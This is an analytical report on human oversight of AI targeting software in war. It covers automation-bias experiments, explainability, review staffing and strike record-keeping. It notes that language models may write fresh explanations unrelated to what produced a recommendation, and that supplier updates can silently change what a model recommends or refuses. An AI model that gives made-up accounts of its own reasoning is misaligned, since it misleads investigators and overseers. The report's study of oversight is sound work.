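Both kinds of explanation improved the overall results. But anyone who accepted all 20 verdicts would have scored 70 percent, so much of the improvement could have come from deferring to software that was usually right. The chatbot group rated its tool slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated theirs, and was the most likely to give up a correct judgement. With only 19 people in each group, the exact percentages are not very reliable.

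Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied advice that combined several sources, as Maven's does. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Software advised them based on both the photographs and the technical details, and was right 75 percent of the time. Written explanations raised the rate at which people accepted correct advice from 70 to 75 percent, but had no detectable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice.

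Some participants could also see the two separate assessments behind the combined advice. When the assessments agreed, these participants rejected wrong advice 25 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw only the combined advice. The experimenters had chosen cases in which the software was wrong just as often when the assessments agreed as when they disagreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. Showing participants that the assessments disagreed made no difference to their decisions.

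This complicates the case for showing an approver every source behind a score. As the screening example showed, agreement between sources strengthens a conclusion only when the sources are independent, but people seem to be persuaded either way. A display that shows three matching sources, but not that two came from the same informant, could be worse than one that shows only the score.

Findings about used-car buyers may not apply to targeting officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that West Point cadets relied on software more sensibly than the public did in a target identification task, but the study compared sources of advice, not explanations. Still, the pattern extends beyond cars and drones. A meta-analysis cited by Mishra and colleagues found that AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further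 on average. Earlier work described in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without examining their logic.

Mishra and colleagues suggest this was because their explanations described how the software reached its advice but added no new evidence about the car. If they are right, an explanation helps most when it gives the reader something to check, so a link to yesterday's image would be more useful than a paragraph about why the software is confident.

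### Three remedies and what each gives up

Scott Sullivan, who wrote the Lieber Institute essay on opaque targeting software, wants explainability to be a priority again. NATO's first AI strategy listed it as a core principle, but he finds no specific goals for it in the revised version. He attributes the change partly to the rush to use generative AI and partly to the belief that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain. A force that insisted on explanations might lose some accuracy, and would certainly lose some speed and choice of models. It would also need to test whether the explanations reflect how the system actually reached its recommendations, because otherwise a supplier could meet the requirement by adding a fluent paragraph to each one.

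Another remedy is to require interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, for certain judgements. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on such models instead of opaque ones with explanations added afterwards. A model for judging whether a man belongs to an armed group might be a short list of facts with a visible weight for each. If Lavender had worked this way, an officer could have seen any weight it gave to changing phones and objected to it once the bombing began.

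Nobody can write a readable rule for recognising a tank from its pixels, so relying on readable rules gives up much of what software does best. A force could still use an opaque detector to find objects and a readable rule to decide what they imply. Even then, a readable rule may not be enough. In one experiment that Mishra and colleagues describe, people who were shown a model's intermediate concepts agreed with it more but were no more accurate. Their agreement matched the model's performance only where they could correct those concepts, so an officer should be able to remove a false fact and see the result change.

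Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, doubts that transparency is necessary. He compares opaque military AI to a combat assault dog, whose handler can't follow its reasoning but learns to sense when it is likely to misbehave. In his "humans-as-handlers" approach, the people who will use a system help train it, try to trick and break it, accompany it on deployment and help diagnose its failures. These handlers are also responsible for what the system does. Probasco and colleagues likewise recommend careful testing under different operational conditions, so that users know where a system performs badly. Their example is a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston, which might not work in Germany or Russia.

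This approach aims to teach handlers when the software is likely to be wrong, which the explanations in the experiments failed to do. It gives up explaining individual targets, so a handler may know that the system does poorly at dusk but not why it chose a particular warehouse. Wood acknowledges that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, and that a fault in networked software, unlike a dog's mistake, can spread to many platforms at once.

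The analogy has two further problems in targeting. A dog handler sees at once when the dog bites the wrong person, but staff who recommend a strike 500 miles away may never learn who was in the building. Without that feedback, they can come to trust a familiar system more than they should. Maven's language models also changed within months in 2026, so an operator who had learned how one model behaved would have had to start again. Wood himself thinks explanations could help an experienced handler but could also dull the handler's instincts, and he wants experiments to settle the question.

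As with the legal duty to verify, the right remedy depends on the kind of judgement. A force can rely on a system's tested performance for finding tanks, but it should use readable rules and evidence that a person can examine when deciding whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting.

### What an approver needs before a strike, and an investigator afterwards

The need for an explanation depends on who is asking and when. Maathuis's *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations* makes this point about cyber operations, where an engineer correcting a model asks different questions from a commander choosing a target.

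An approver usually has minutes to decide about the target, and so mainly needs evidence. For the warehouse, that means the dated images and the intercepted call, with any copies marked as copies, and any conflicting report. Instead of a raw score, the screen should show the measured error rate for this kind of building in this kind of terrain, or show that nobody has measured it. A counterfactual, such as "if the trucks belong to the mill, there is no case for this target", is worth adding if somebody can still check it. The reasons for striking at all, and for using this weapon, should come from an officer who can answer questions about them. A heatmap or a well-written paragraph doesn't make up for evidence that nobody can open or check in the time available.

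An investigator has to find out why the software produced the recommendation, and may have weeks to do it. Heatmaps, attributions and chains of reasoning are more useful at this stage, because the investigator can treat them as leads and test them. If the force has kept the original inputs and the same version of the model, investigators can run it again without the old database label, then without the intercepted call, then without both, repeating each run several times because the outputs vary. They also need to know what the approver's screen showed. They shouldn't ask the language model why it recommended the warehouse and take the reply as testimony, because the model would write a new explanation that might have little to do with what produced the original recommendation.

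## Do people catch bad recommendations, and which kinds of review help?

An approver who has dated evidence on the screen still has to notice when a recommendation is wrong. They may follow bad advice, which is an error of commission, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it, which is an error of omission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI programs that look for security flaws in computer code, takes this distinction from research on human operators. People can also reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In the experiments closest to targeting, people's responses ranged from heavy deference to distrust, depending on who took part and what they could check.

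### Early experiments with civilians

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them a series of eight grey images, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

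When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online, where it was worse than chance. The robot had told them it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference, since people also reversed 65 percent of their answers when a plain machine that only displayed text disagreed with them.

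These participants could no longer see the marked images, so they had nothing to check. Those who changed their first answer had been only about 50 percent confident in it, compared with about 66 percent for those who kept theirs. Changing a near-guess on the advice of a competent partner can be sensible, but their mistake was to assume the robot was competent without knowing its record. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not model real military procedures. It is most like the situation of a reviewer who has a score but no evidence.

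Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide. An AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer. They did so 23 percent of the time.

Among people advised by AI, the estimated chance of switching was 19 percent for those least familiar with AI, 29 percent for those in the middle, and 22 percent for those most familiar. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. But the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make staff trust it more before they learn where it fails.

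### Experiments with military participants

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public in 9 percent. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

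The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the public hardly reacted to that information. Military education may explain both results, but the study can't establish this. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the public's 52 percent. However, adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap.

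Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include cases where people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The largest military study found that personnel distrusted AI targeting information. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was largest when expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received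 more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

This comparison shows whether people trust software less than an analyst, but not whether they notice when either is wrong. An officer who approves 70 percent of the analysts' targets and 60 percent of the software's is averse to software but could still miss every mistake. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, the added detail led to "more thoughtful evaluations". But it might simply have made people more comfortable approving targets.

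The Israeli result and an officer's account of 20-second reviews in Gaza could both be true, though they seem hard to reconcile. A person may distrust software in a one-off test and still approve its output quickly when commanders have set a quick procedure and want more targets. Kahn and colleagues instead think the reports of such hasty decisions were probably wrong.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 81 Australian officer cadets to act as gunners protecting their colleagues. Each cadet watched 12 clips of a stranger who produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct AI label, some had a wrong one and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to how often cadets decided correctly, even when the researchers blurred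 and darkened the film for a second group.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, suggests that the cadets trusted their own eyes. However, they often misjudged what they saw. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. When the film was clear and the stranger wore a uniform and had a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent with the rifle and 32 percent with the camera. Correct labels did not noticeably improve these chances, even though they could have prevented mistaken shootings. But the second group had only 27 cadets, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

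*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) examines the kind of judgement that the law leaves to a person. In the study, 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, from saving all the civilians to saving all the soldiers. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

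We can't call these changes errors, because the dilemma has no agreed answer. The study also had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But weighing civilian harm against military advantage is a similar judgement, so even a commander who makes it personally may be swayed by whichever consideration the adviser raised last.

### How far the results carry over to trained staff

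Training seems to help, since the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as comparable civilians. But cadets are not experienced officers, and fewer than half of those invited to the West Point study completed it. Kahn and colleagues want similar tests with mid-career officers and non-commissioned officers, who may be more or less prone to these errors.

The experiments also leave out much of what makes review difficult. Holbrook's robot disagreed half the time, whereas a tool in service may be right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, adds that people defer to machines more under the stress typical of war. No participant had spent ten hours on shift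 with a commander asking for more targets. A trained officer would probably start out more careful than a civilian, but could become less careful after a month with a tool that is nearly always right.

The aircraft test could not measure errors of omission, because it let people correct an answer only after they received advice. Some staff reportedly made this kind of error before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag old records. The West Point results therefore don't show whether cadets would have caught that mistake.

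### Which kinds of review have evidence behind them?

Researchers have tested some ways of reviewing recommendations in experiments, though mostly on tasks very different from targeting. The argument for others is based on practice in medicine, aviation and airport security.

| Arrangement | Evidence | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Direct, mostly from civilian tasks | Stop people from abandoning a correct first answer |
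| Writing a reason in one's own words | Direct but thin and mixed | Show that the writer checked anything |
| A second reviewer with independent sources | Inferred from medicine, where two doctors often read the same mammogram | Help if both reviewers rely on the same record |
| Planted false targets | Inferred from airport security, where screeners see fake weapons in X-ray images | Test for mistakes that nobody thought to plant |
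| Compulsory escalation of doubtful cases | Inferred from aviation, where pilots must abandon an unstable landing | Catch a wrong target that raises no doubts |
| Audits of random samples | Inferred from medicine, where laboratories recheck some smears first read as normal | Protect the targets outside the sample |
| Practice without the tool | Inferred from aviation, where pilots practise flying by hand | Give a reviewer enough time |

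*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments also decided first, with very different results. These experiments show that deciding first isn't enough when people can't go back to the evidence. They don't show that it is useless, because neither had a comparison group that saw the advice straight away.

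Other experiments support showing people the evidence without the model's judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters became significantly less accurate when a mistaken model gave them evidence, reasoning and a judgement together. When they saw no judgement from the model, the decline was smaller and not statistically significant.

However, hiding the model's answer can keep people from benefiting when the model is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy from 44 to 61 percent on questions the model got right, but gave them no significant gain on questions it got wrong. Other participants, who worked on parts of each question without seeing the model's answers, did not show the same over-reliance, but they scored only 36 percent on the questions the model got right.

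In targeting, it is also difficult to hide the software's recommendation from reviewers. If the software chose every site in the queue, reviewers already know it flagged each one as a target. Getting their independent judgement first requires mixing in ordinary buildings and asking "What is this?" instead of "Is this a barracks?"

The reviewer's first judgement is most useful if disagreements with the software go to another person. Suppose the software sorts 1,000 sites into military and civilian and gets 900 right, and a reviewer working independently is also right 90 percent of the time. The two will disagree about 180 sites, including 90 of the software's 100 mistakes. If reviewers then defer to the software as often as Holbrook's laboratory group did, they will keep only about 38 of those 90 correct answers. If every disagreement goes to another person who can look for new evidence, that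 person will re-examine all 90 mistakes.

Having reviewers write a reason may help, but it matters what they are asked. Tossell's cadets explained their choices after each piece of advice and still changed them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think harder about AI-generated plans for writing tasks. People missed the fewest errors with prompts about the plan's assumptions and the most with "what if" questions. The difference was modest, and the task was very different from targeting. A comparable prompt for a target might ask what must still be true of the building and what evidence from this month supports it. Given an empty text box, reviewers are more likely to write "military facility, confirmed", perhaps copied from the software's summary.

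A second reviewer also has to work independently. In Tossell's study, people changed 48 percent of answers after advice from a human and 49 percent after advice from a robot. A reviewer who reads a colleague's conclusion first may therefore defer to it much as people defer to software. If the first reviewer used the official database and a drone image, the second could start with public maps and recent commercial imagery.

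Planting false targets in the queue would let a commander estimate how many mistakes reviewers catch, which approvals alone can't show. If reviewers saw 20 planted cases a day and caught 60 percent of them, the estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points after one day, but only by about eight after a week. The planted cases need to resemble real failures, such as an old military entry with a new image of a playground. They might also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare, in line with Lyell and Coiera's finding. A separate safeguard would have to remove every planted case before it could reach a weapon.

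Compulsory escalation works better when specific facts trigger it than when reviewers are told to report doubts. The people who deferred to Holbrook's robot were less confident, so doubt is a useful signal, but a tired or hurried reviewer may not admit to it. A rule could require escalation when the newest image is more than a month old, when two sources conflict, or when civilians also use the site. Such rules still depend on people obeying them. Airline crews often continue unstable landings they should abandon, and senior commanders reportedly bypassed the database warnings about old Iranian targets. Whoever receives an escalated case therefore needs the authority to remove a target, and shouldn't be responsible for the number of strikes.

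A random audit estimates the error rate of the whole process. If 2 percent of the 1,000 targets approved each day are wrong, there are 20 mistakes a day. A daily audit of 50 targets will find one of them on average, and will find none about 36 percent of the time. After a month, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. Audits can therefore help decide whether to slow or stop a system, but they are a poor way to protect any particular building, because on average 19 mistakes a day would still go through. They are much more useful before a strike, when a mistake can still be corrected.

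The nine-country study indirectly supports practice without the tool, since people who had done better in the practice rounds were slightly less likely to change their answers. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood a subject well, although they had learned the least. Staff may therefore not notice their own skills declining. Building some target folders from the original reports, without the software, would show whether reviewers can still recognise a mistake.

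### How many people would proper review take?

If there are 1,000 targets to review, as there were on the first day of the Iran war, spending half an hour on each takes 500 hours of work, or a ten-hour shift for 50 people. If software recommends that many every day, a team of ten working the same shift has six minutes for each target.

| Choice | Reviewers | Recommendations a day | Review time per target |
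|---|---|---|---|
| Add staff | 50 | 1,000 | 30 minutes |
| Cap the output | 10 | 200 | 30 minutes |
| Shrink the review | 10 | 1,000 | 6 minutes |
| Add staff and an independent second reviewer | 100 | 1,000 | 30 minutes from each |

Each target can get less review without anyone deciding that it should, because the software can produce more targets while the number of reviewers stays the same. To prevent this, a commander has to decide to add staff or cap the output. Otherwise, the file will still show that a person approved each target, even as review shrinks. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Bode similarly argues that a person placed only at the end of the process may have control in name only.

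The other safeguards take time too. If each of the 180 disagreements in the earlier example needs another hour, that requires 18 more people. Auditing 50 targets for an hour each requires five more people, and reviewing 20 planted cases requires one more, bringing the total to 74.

This is small compared with the labour that software reportedly saves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. Adding 74 reviewers to the team of 20 would still keep it below 5 percent of the old size. On Palantir's own figures for planning 1,000 strikes, the software would still save 87 percent of the original labour after 500 hours of review were added.

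At the Iran war's early average of about 340 targets a day, half-hour reviews would have needed only 17 people on shift. Finding reviewers who can recognise a mistake is harder, because training an analyst takes much longer than increasing the software's output. A command could save some time by giving ten minutes to a tank in open country and an hour to a building in a town. If 800 of the 1,000 recommendations were easier cases, the work would fall from 500 hours to about 333. But somebody has to sort the cases correctly, and the Minab entry would have looked like an ordinary military site.

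A cap would also restore a limit that slow human work used to impose. Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with software that produces 50 a day. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany point out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't strike everything. One response they explore is to allow software-assisted strikes that would harm civilians only when the target is high-value. That would shorten the queue of targets and reduce the destruction. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies fighting with deep hostility would destroy much less without the software.

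### Would slower review lose battles?

Speed has military value. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists faster targeting cycles as one attraction of these tools. If one side spends half an hour checking a missile launcher and the other strikes in two minutes, the first side may miss its chance to hit the launcher and lose people to the missile.

But this objection applies much less to planned strikes on fixed sites. Reviewers can work on these in parallel, so with enough of them the review adds half an hour to each target rather than 500 hours to the campaign. A bridge will still be there half an hour later. The staff may have known about it for years, and can do most of the checking before the war starts. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, ideally, AI would take over technical detail and leave people more time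 for strategic choices and compliance with the law. It is easiest to use the saved time this way in planned strikes.

A reviewer may have only a few minutes to check a mobile launcher before a strike. Staff can decide in advance which features identify a launcher, which nearby places to avoid, and which weapon to use in a town. The reviewer then checks only what could have changed, such as whether the vehicle is really a launcher and whether people are standing near it. If there is too little time for those checks, the law may require the force to let the target go. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock 2023) reports that Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked whether the law of war "sets a speed limit". The law gives no number of minutes, but the duty to verify effectively limits speed whenever a check is feasible.

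Urgent defence against an incoming missile leaves no time for a half-hour review, and even a six-minute one may come too late. People have to do most of the work beforehand by deciding what the system may engage and where, testing it near friendly aircraft, and training crews to recognise its failures. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air defence system killed three people. Faulty automated identification contributed, as did an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. A rule that always favoured the machine or always favoured the crew would have failed in one of these cases.

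Commanders may be tempted to treat every strike as urgent, so the exception needs limits. It should depend on what would happen during the delay, such as a missile landing or a launcher escaping, not on how many targets the plan assigns to that day. The school at Minab was in a fixed building, and the United States chose when to begin its campaign. Taking half an hour to look at a recent image would not have exposed American forces to an incoming attack.

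## What records would let someone reconstruct the decision later?

A year after a strike, even a careful reviewer will have forgotten most of the details. Anyone who then wants to know why a force hit a particular building depends on what the staff and their software recorded. That can include three kinds of information:

| Kind | What it holds | Example | What it can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
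| Event log | Who did what, and when | "07:48, commander approves" | Why the commander approved |
| Provenance | Where information came from, how old it is, and what people or software did to it | "Drone image, 28 May, cropped 2 June" | Whether anyone relied on the image |
| Rationale | Why people chose this target and this effect | "The brigade's only ammunition store nearby" | Whether the reason was true, or the real one |

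Software can produce the log automatically, and most of the provenance too if its designers plan for it. People have to supply the rationale.

### A complete log without a reason

Early on 17 June 2007, during a battle with the Taliban, Dutch F-16s bombed a walled family compound in Chora, Afghanistan. Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024), named after the compound's military number, reconstructs the attack from court files and counts at least 11 civilian deaths. Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state. Bamnios's *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)* reproduces much of the 2022 judgment in English.

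The strike was well logged. The officer in charge of air support recorded bombings at 03:10, 03:32 and 03:43, after "positive identification" by a controller on the ground. "Positive identification" meant only that the pilot was aiming at the building somebody had already picked. In their own report, the controller called the compound an "enemy firing position" and gave the source as "own troops in front".

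Nobody could show why the site was a target that night. The task force had marked enemy units in the area about 20 hours before the bombing, and a platoon had come under fire from that direction about 15 hours before. The state conceded that this information alone could not justify the strike. It argued that newer intelligence must have existed, perhaps about Taliban commanders inside, and that staff had not recorded everything. Airwars reports that dozens of pages of logbooks contained nothing to confirm that such intelligence existed. The ministry said the evidence must have been lost, while the victims' lawyer thought it had probably never existed.

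The court ruled for the victims because the state had not shown grounds on which a reasonable commander could have attacked the compound. It did not find that the compound was civilian, and the task force may have had a good reason for the attack. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, which helps war victims seek reparations, the defence minister still maintained in 2023 that the intelligence must have existed, but she did not appeal. Mark Lattimer of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights told Airwars that if the court had accepted the state's argument, armed forces everywhere would have had a motive to keep no records.

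### What a full record holds

The invented warehouse from the discussion of explanations can show what the Chora logbooks lacked. Suppose software nominates the warehouse as an ammunition store on 3 June, and an aircraft destroys it that morning. The owners of the flour mill next door then say it held flour and that six of their workers died there.

| What to record | Thin record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
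| Source items, with dates | "Multiple sources" | Drone images of 28 May and 2 June; an ally's summary of a call on 1 June; a 2019 database entry; an April report that the mill had leased the building |
| Model and software version | Nothing | Exact versions of the image detector and the language model |
| Settings and thresholds | Score 0.90 | Score 0.90 since 28 May; threshold cut from 0.92 to 0.85 on 2 June because the daily list was short |
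| Prompts and outputs | Nothing | "Summarise the evidence that this is an ammunition store", with the full answer, which omits the lease |
| Rejected alternatives | Nothing | Striking a different depot; using a smaller bomb; waiting for a drone pass at noon |
| What the reviewer's screen showed | Nothing | The label, score and summary; the lease report was behind a tab nobody opened |
| Time spent | Time of approval | Analyst, four minutes; commander, 50 seconds |
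| Changes and dissent | Nothing | The legal adviser asked for a newer image; staff replied that no drone was free |
| The approver's own reasons | "Approved" | "The brigade attacks tomorrow and this is its only store nearby. The mill is closed today." |
| Result | "Target destroyed" | No secondary explosion; flour in the ruins; six reported dead |

Both records show that a person approved the strike, and when. Only the full record shows that the warehouse was flagged that day because somebody had lowered the threshold, not because anything had changed at the site. It also shows that the force already held a report contradicting the label, and that the analyst's one-sided prompt may have kept that report out of the summary. It records the commander's belief that the mill was closed, so an investigator can ask who told the commander that. It also shows that the strike could have waited until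 noon.

With the full record, the staff can also search for every other building that entered the list with a score between 0.85 and 0.92. That search may matter more than explaining the first strike, because the force may not have hit all of them yet.

Published proposals cover only part of this list. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, would log the model and its version, the prompts, the rules that took effect, human interventions and the outcome. The Cove suggests that reviews after a strike name the model, its confidence, the evidence of verification, and any doubts about the training data. Neither list asks for the approver's own reasons or the rejected options, so a force could follow both and still be unable to explain a strike like the one at Chora. (The Cove's separate script of legal questions would capture some of the reasoning, if staff kept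 the answers.)

It is realistic to expect staff to record why they chose a weapon. In a summary of its investigation into a strike on Islamic State snipers, CENTCOM described who requested the strike, who evaluated it, and how specialists chose the weapon and fuse to achieve the intended effect with less collateral damage.

Even a full record can't prove that the approver's stated reason was the real one. But if the approver gives the reason before the strike, nobody can tailor it to the result.

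### Why an output may be impossible to reproduce

Investigators often can't reproduce the software's recommendation by running it again, because the data have changed. If an analyst corrects the warehouse's database entry after the strike, for example, the old entry may disappear. A frozen snapshot would solve this by copying the source items, database entries and screen contents at the moment of approval. At 100 megabytes each, snapshots for the 13,000 targets struck in the first weeks of the Iran war would take up 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Complete drone videos would need much more space, but a snapshot needs only the clips that staff or software used.

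Models change too. Wei and Shu warn of "version drift", in which a supplier's update alters what a model recommends or refuses to do. They want the armed forces to decide when versions change and to be able to go back to an earlier one. A force that stayed on an old version for years would miss improvements, so it could update its models but keep a working copy of each old version. The copy has to include the settings, any hidden instructions, and the search tool used to select documents for the model.

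Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently each time. Staff therefore have to save the original output when it appears. Rerunning the model many times can still show how typical that output was, and rerunning it without a particular input can show how much that input mattered. If the model recommends the warehouse in 45 of 50 runs with the 2019 database entry and in 5 of 50 without it, the entry probably led to the recommendation. If it recommends the warehouse in only 2 of 50 runs with all the original inputs, the commander acted on an output the model rarely produces.

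Suppliers also guard their software. When an operator can see a model only through the supplier's interface and documents, it may be impossible to work out why the model suppressed or changed an output. Wei and Shu call this "audit asymmetry". In their design, the state owns the software layer around the model and logs the model's inputs and outputs. The proposal is conceptual and untested, but this logging doesn't require the supplier to reveal trade secrets.

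The log can't show what happened inside the model, so investigators also need rights under the contract. The supplier could agree to keep retired versions for a fixed number of years, let security-cleared investigators test them, and answer technical questions. These duties should continue after the contract ends. An inquiry into the first strikes on Iran, for example, might need to test Claude, whose maker no longer works for the Pentagon.

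An ally may control some of the evidence, and contracts with suppliers don't help with that. In October 2014 a Dutch officer at the coalition's air command in Qatar was helping decide whether Dutch aircraft could carry out a strike. He wrote that he had to take the American collateral damage estimate on trust because he wasn't allowed to see it. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), a Dutch commission of inquiry, found his message in the defence ministry's emails. Allies could agree before an operation to keep the evidence behind anything they share and to show it to an inquiry with security clearance. Until they do, an accurate record of a case like this would include the note "relied on American estimate, not seen".

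### The missing Hawija footage

The commission was investigating a Dutch strike on an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, on the night of 2 June 2015. Explosives inside the factory blew up and flattened the surrounding industrial zone. The commission puts the civilian death toll at 70 or more, and The Intercept (2022) cites research that found at least 85.

A Dutch F-16 filmed the damage the next morning. In January 2021 the commission first asked for all footage. Officers at one air base told the commission that the flight had never happened, while the ministry had listed the footage as present but classified. In November 2022 the ministry said someone had judged the footage irrelevant and overwritten it. The ministry found the footage in March 2025, two months after the commission published its main report.

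The rest of the mission's archive was no easier to get. The ministry said it was in the defence archive, but archivists there had spent seven years trying to get it from the officer responsible. The ministry then said it was at a military history institute, whose director later said it had never been there. A USB stick arrived with nothing readable on it. A DVD that arrived almost four months later included instructions for the fire brigade but nothing specific about the bombing.

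In 2021 the ministry gave the commission a video of the attack that was two minutes and 17 seconds long. Much later, the commission established that the video was an edited compilation that included 26 seconds from the morning flight but left out the damage to nearby residential areas. The defence minister had seen the same version a week after the strike.

A tamper-evident log could have revealed the editing at once. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from a file's contents, and changing a single frame produces a different hash. If each log entry contains the file's hash and the hash of the previous entry, anyone who changes an old entry creates a mismatch with the next one. Someone outside the unit has to keep a copy of the latest hash, because otherwise the unit could change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. Even then, the log shows only that nobody has altered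 the files since staff logged them. It can't show whether the contents are true or whether staff logged everything.

The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija concluded that defence officials and soldiers had obstructed its search for the truth. A second inquiry, which the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026) summarises for parliament, found no sign that anyone had withheld the footage on purpose. It blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and confusion over terms, among other things. It also found that the footage had limited operational value in 2015, because American drone images were better. Both inquiries found the originals had existed throughout. Whatever the reason, a single reference number for all records of a strike, and a named person responsible for the file, would have made the footage much harder to overlook.

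The American files on Hawija did preserve some of the reasoning. In emails quoted by The Intercept, Central Command's chief of targets wrote that his staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target just to make the CDE [collateral damage estimate] 'executable'". He added that the estimation method did not account for secondary explosions. The estimate for a bomb factory therefore left out the main danger, and the only other building expected to be affected was a shed.

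An event log would have shown several revisions and then an acceptable estimate. The email suggests staff were working towards a particular result. That can be legitimate, since changing the bomb or timing to protect civilians is part of their job. To tell whether they had reduced the danger to civilians or only the estimate, an investigator would need each version of the estimate and the reason for each change.

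### Using the record

Staff should first use a record to correct the database, without waiting for an inquiry. In the warehouse case, they could fix the 2019 entry the same day and find every other target that relied on it. A correction kept only in the strike file would have the same problem as the analyst's note about the Minab school, which never reached the official entry.

Instructors could use old records as exercises, hiding the result and asking trainees whether they would approve the target. The instructors would also need the files on rejected nominations, because trainees who see only approved targets won't learn what a good objection looks like.

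Courts may need a record many years after a strike. According to Just Security, the judges in the Chora case said the military must keep such information for as long as victims can bring a claim, which is five years in the Netherlands. The judgment came 15 years after the bombing, so automatic deletion has to stop once somebody makes a claim. Inquiries can also lose evidence to scheduled deletion. The Hawija commission destroyed its approved interview records four weeks after publishing its report, as its interview protocol required. When it reopened the case, it had to rely on its own analysis of what witnesses had said.

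Secrecy can keep even a good record out of court. Hawija victims are also suing the Dutch state, which says it carried out a careful analysis before the strike. But according to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, the state says it can't produce the targeting package because most of it is classified American information. The court assigned separate judges to assess that claim, so someone other than the ministry decides whether the secrecy is justified. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to a Dutch Ministry of Defence note (2026).

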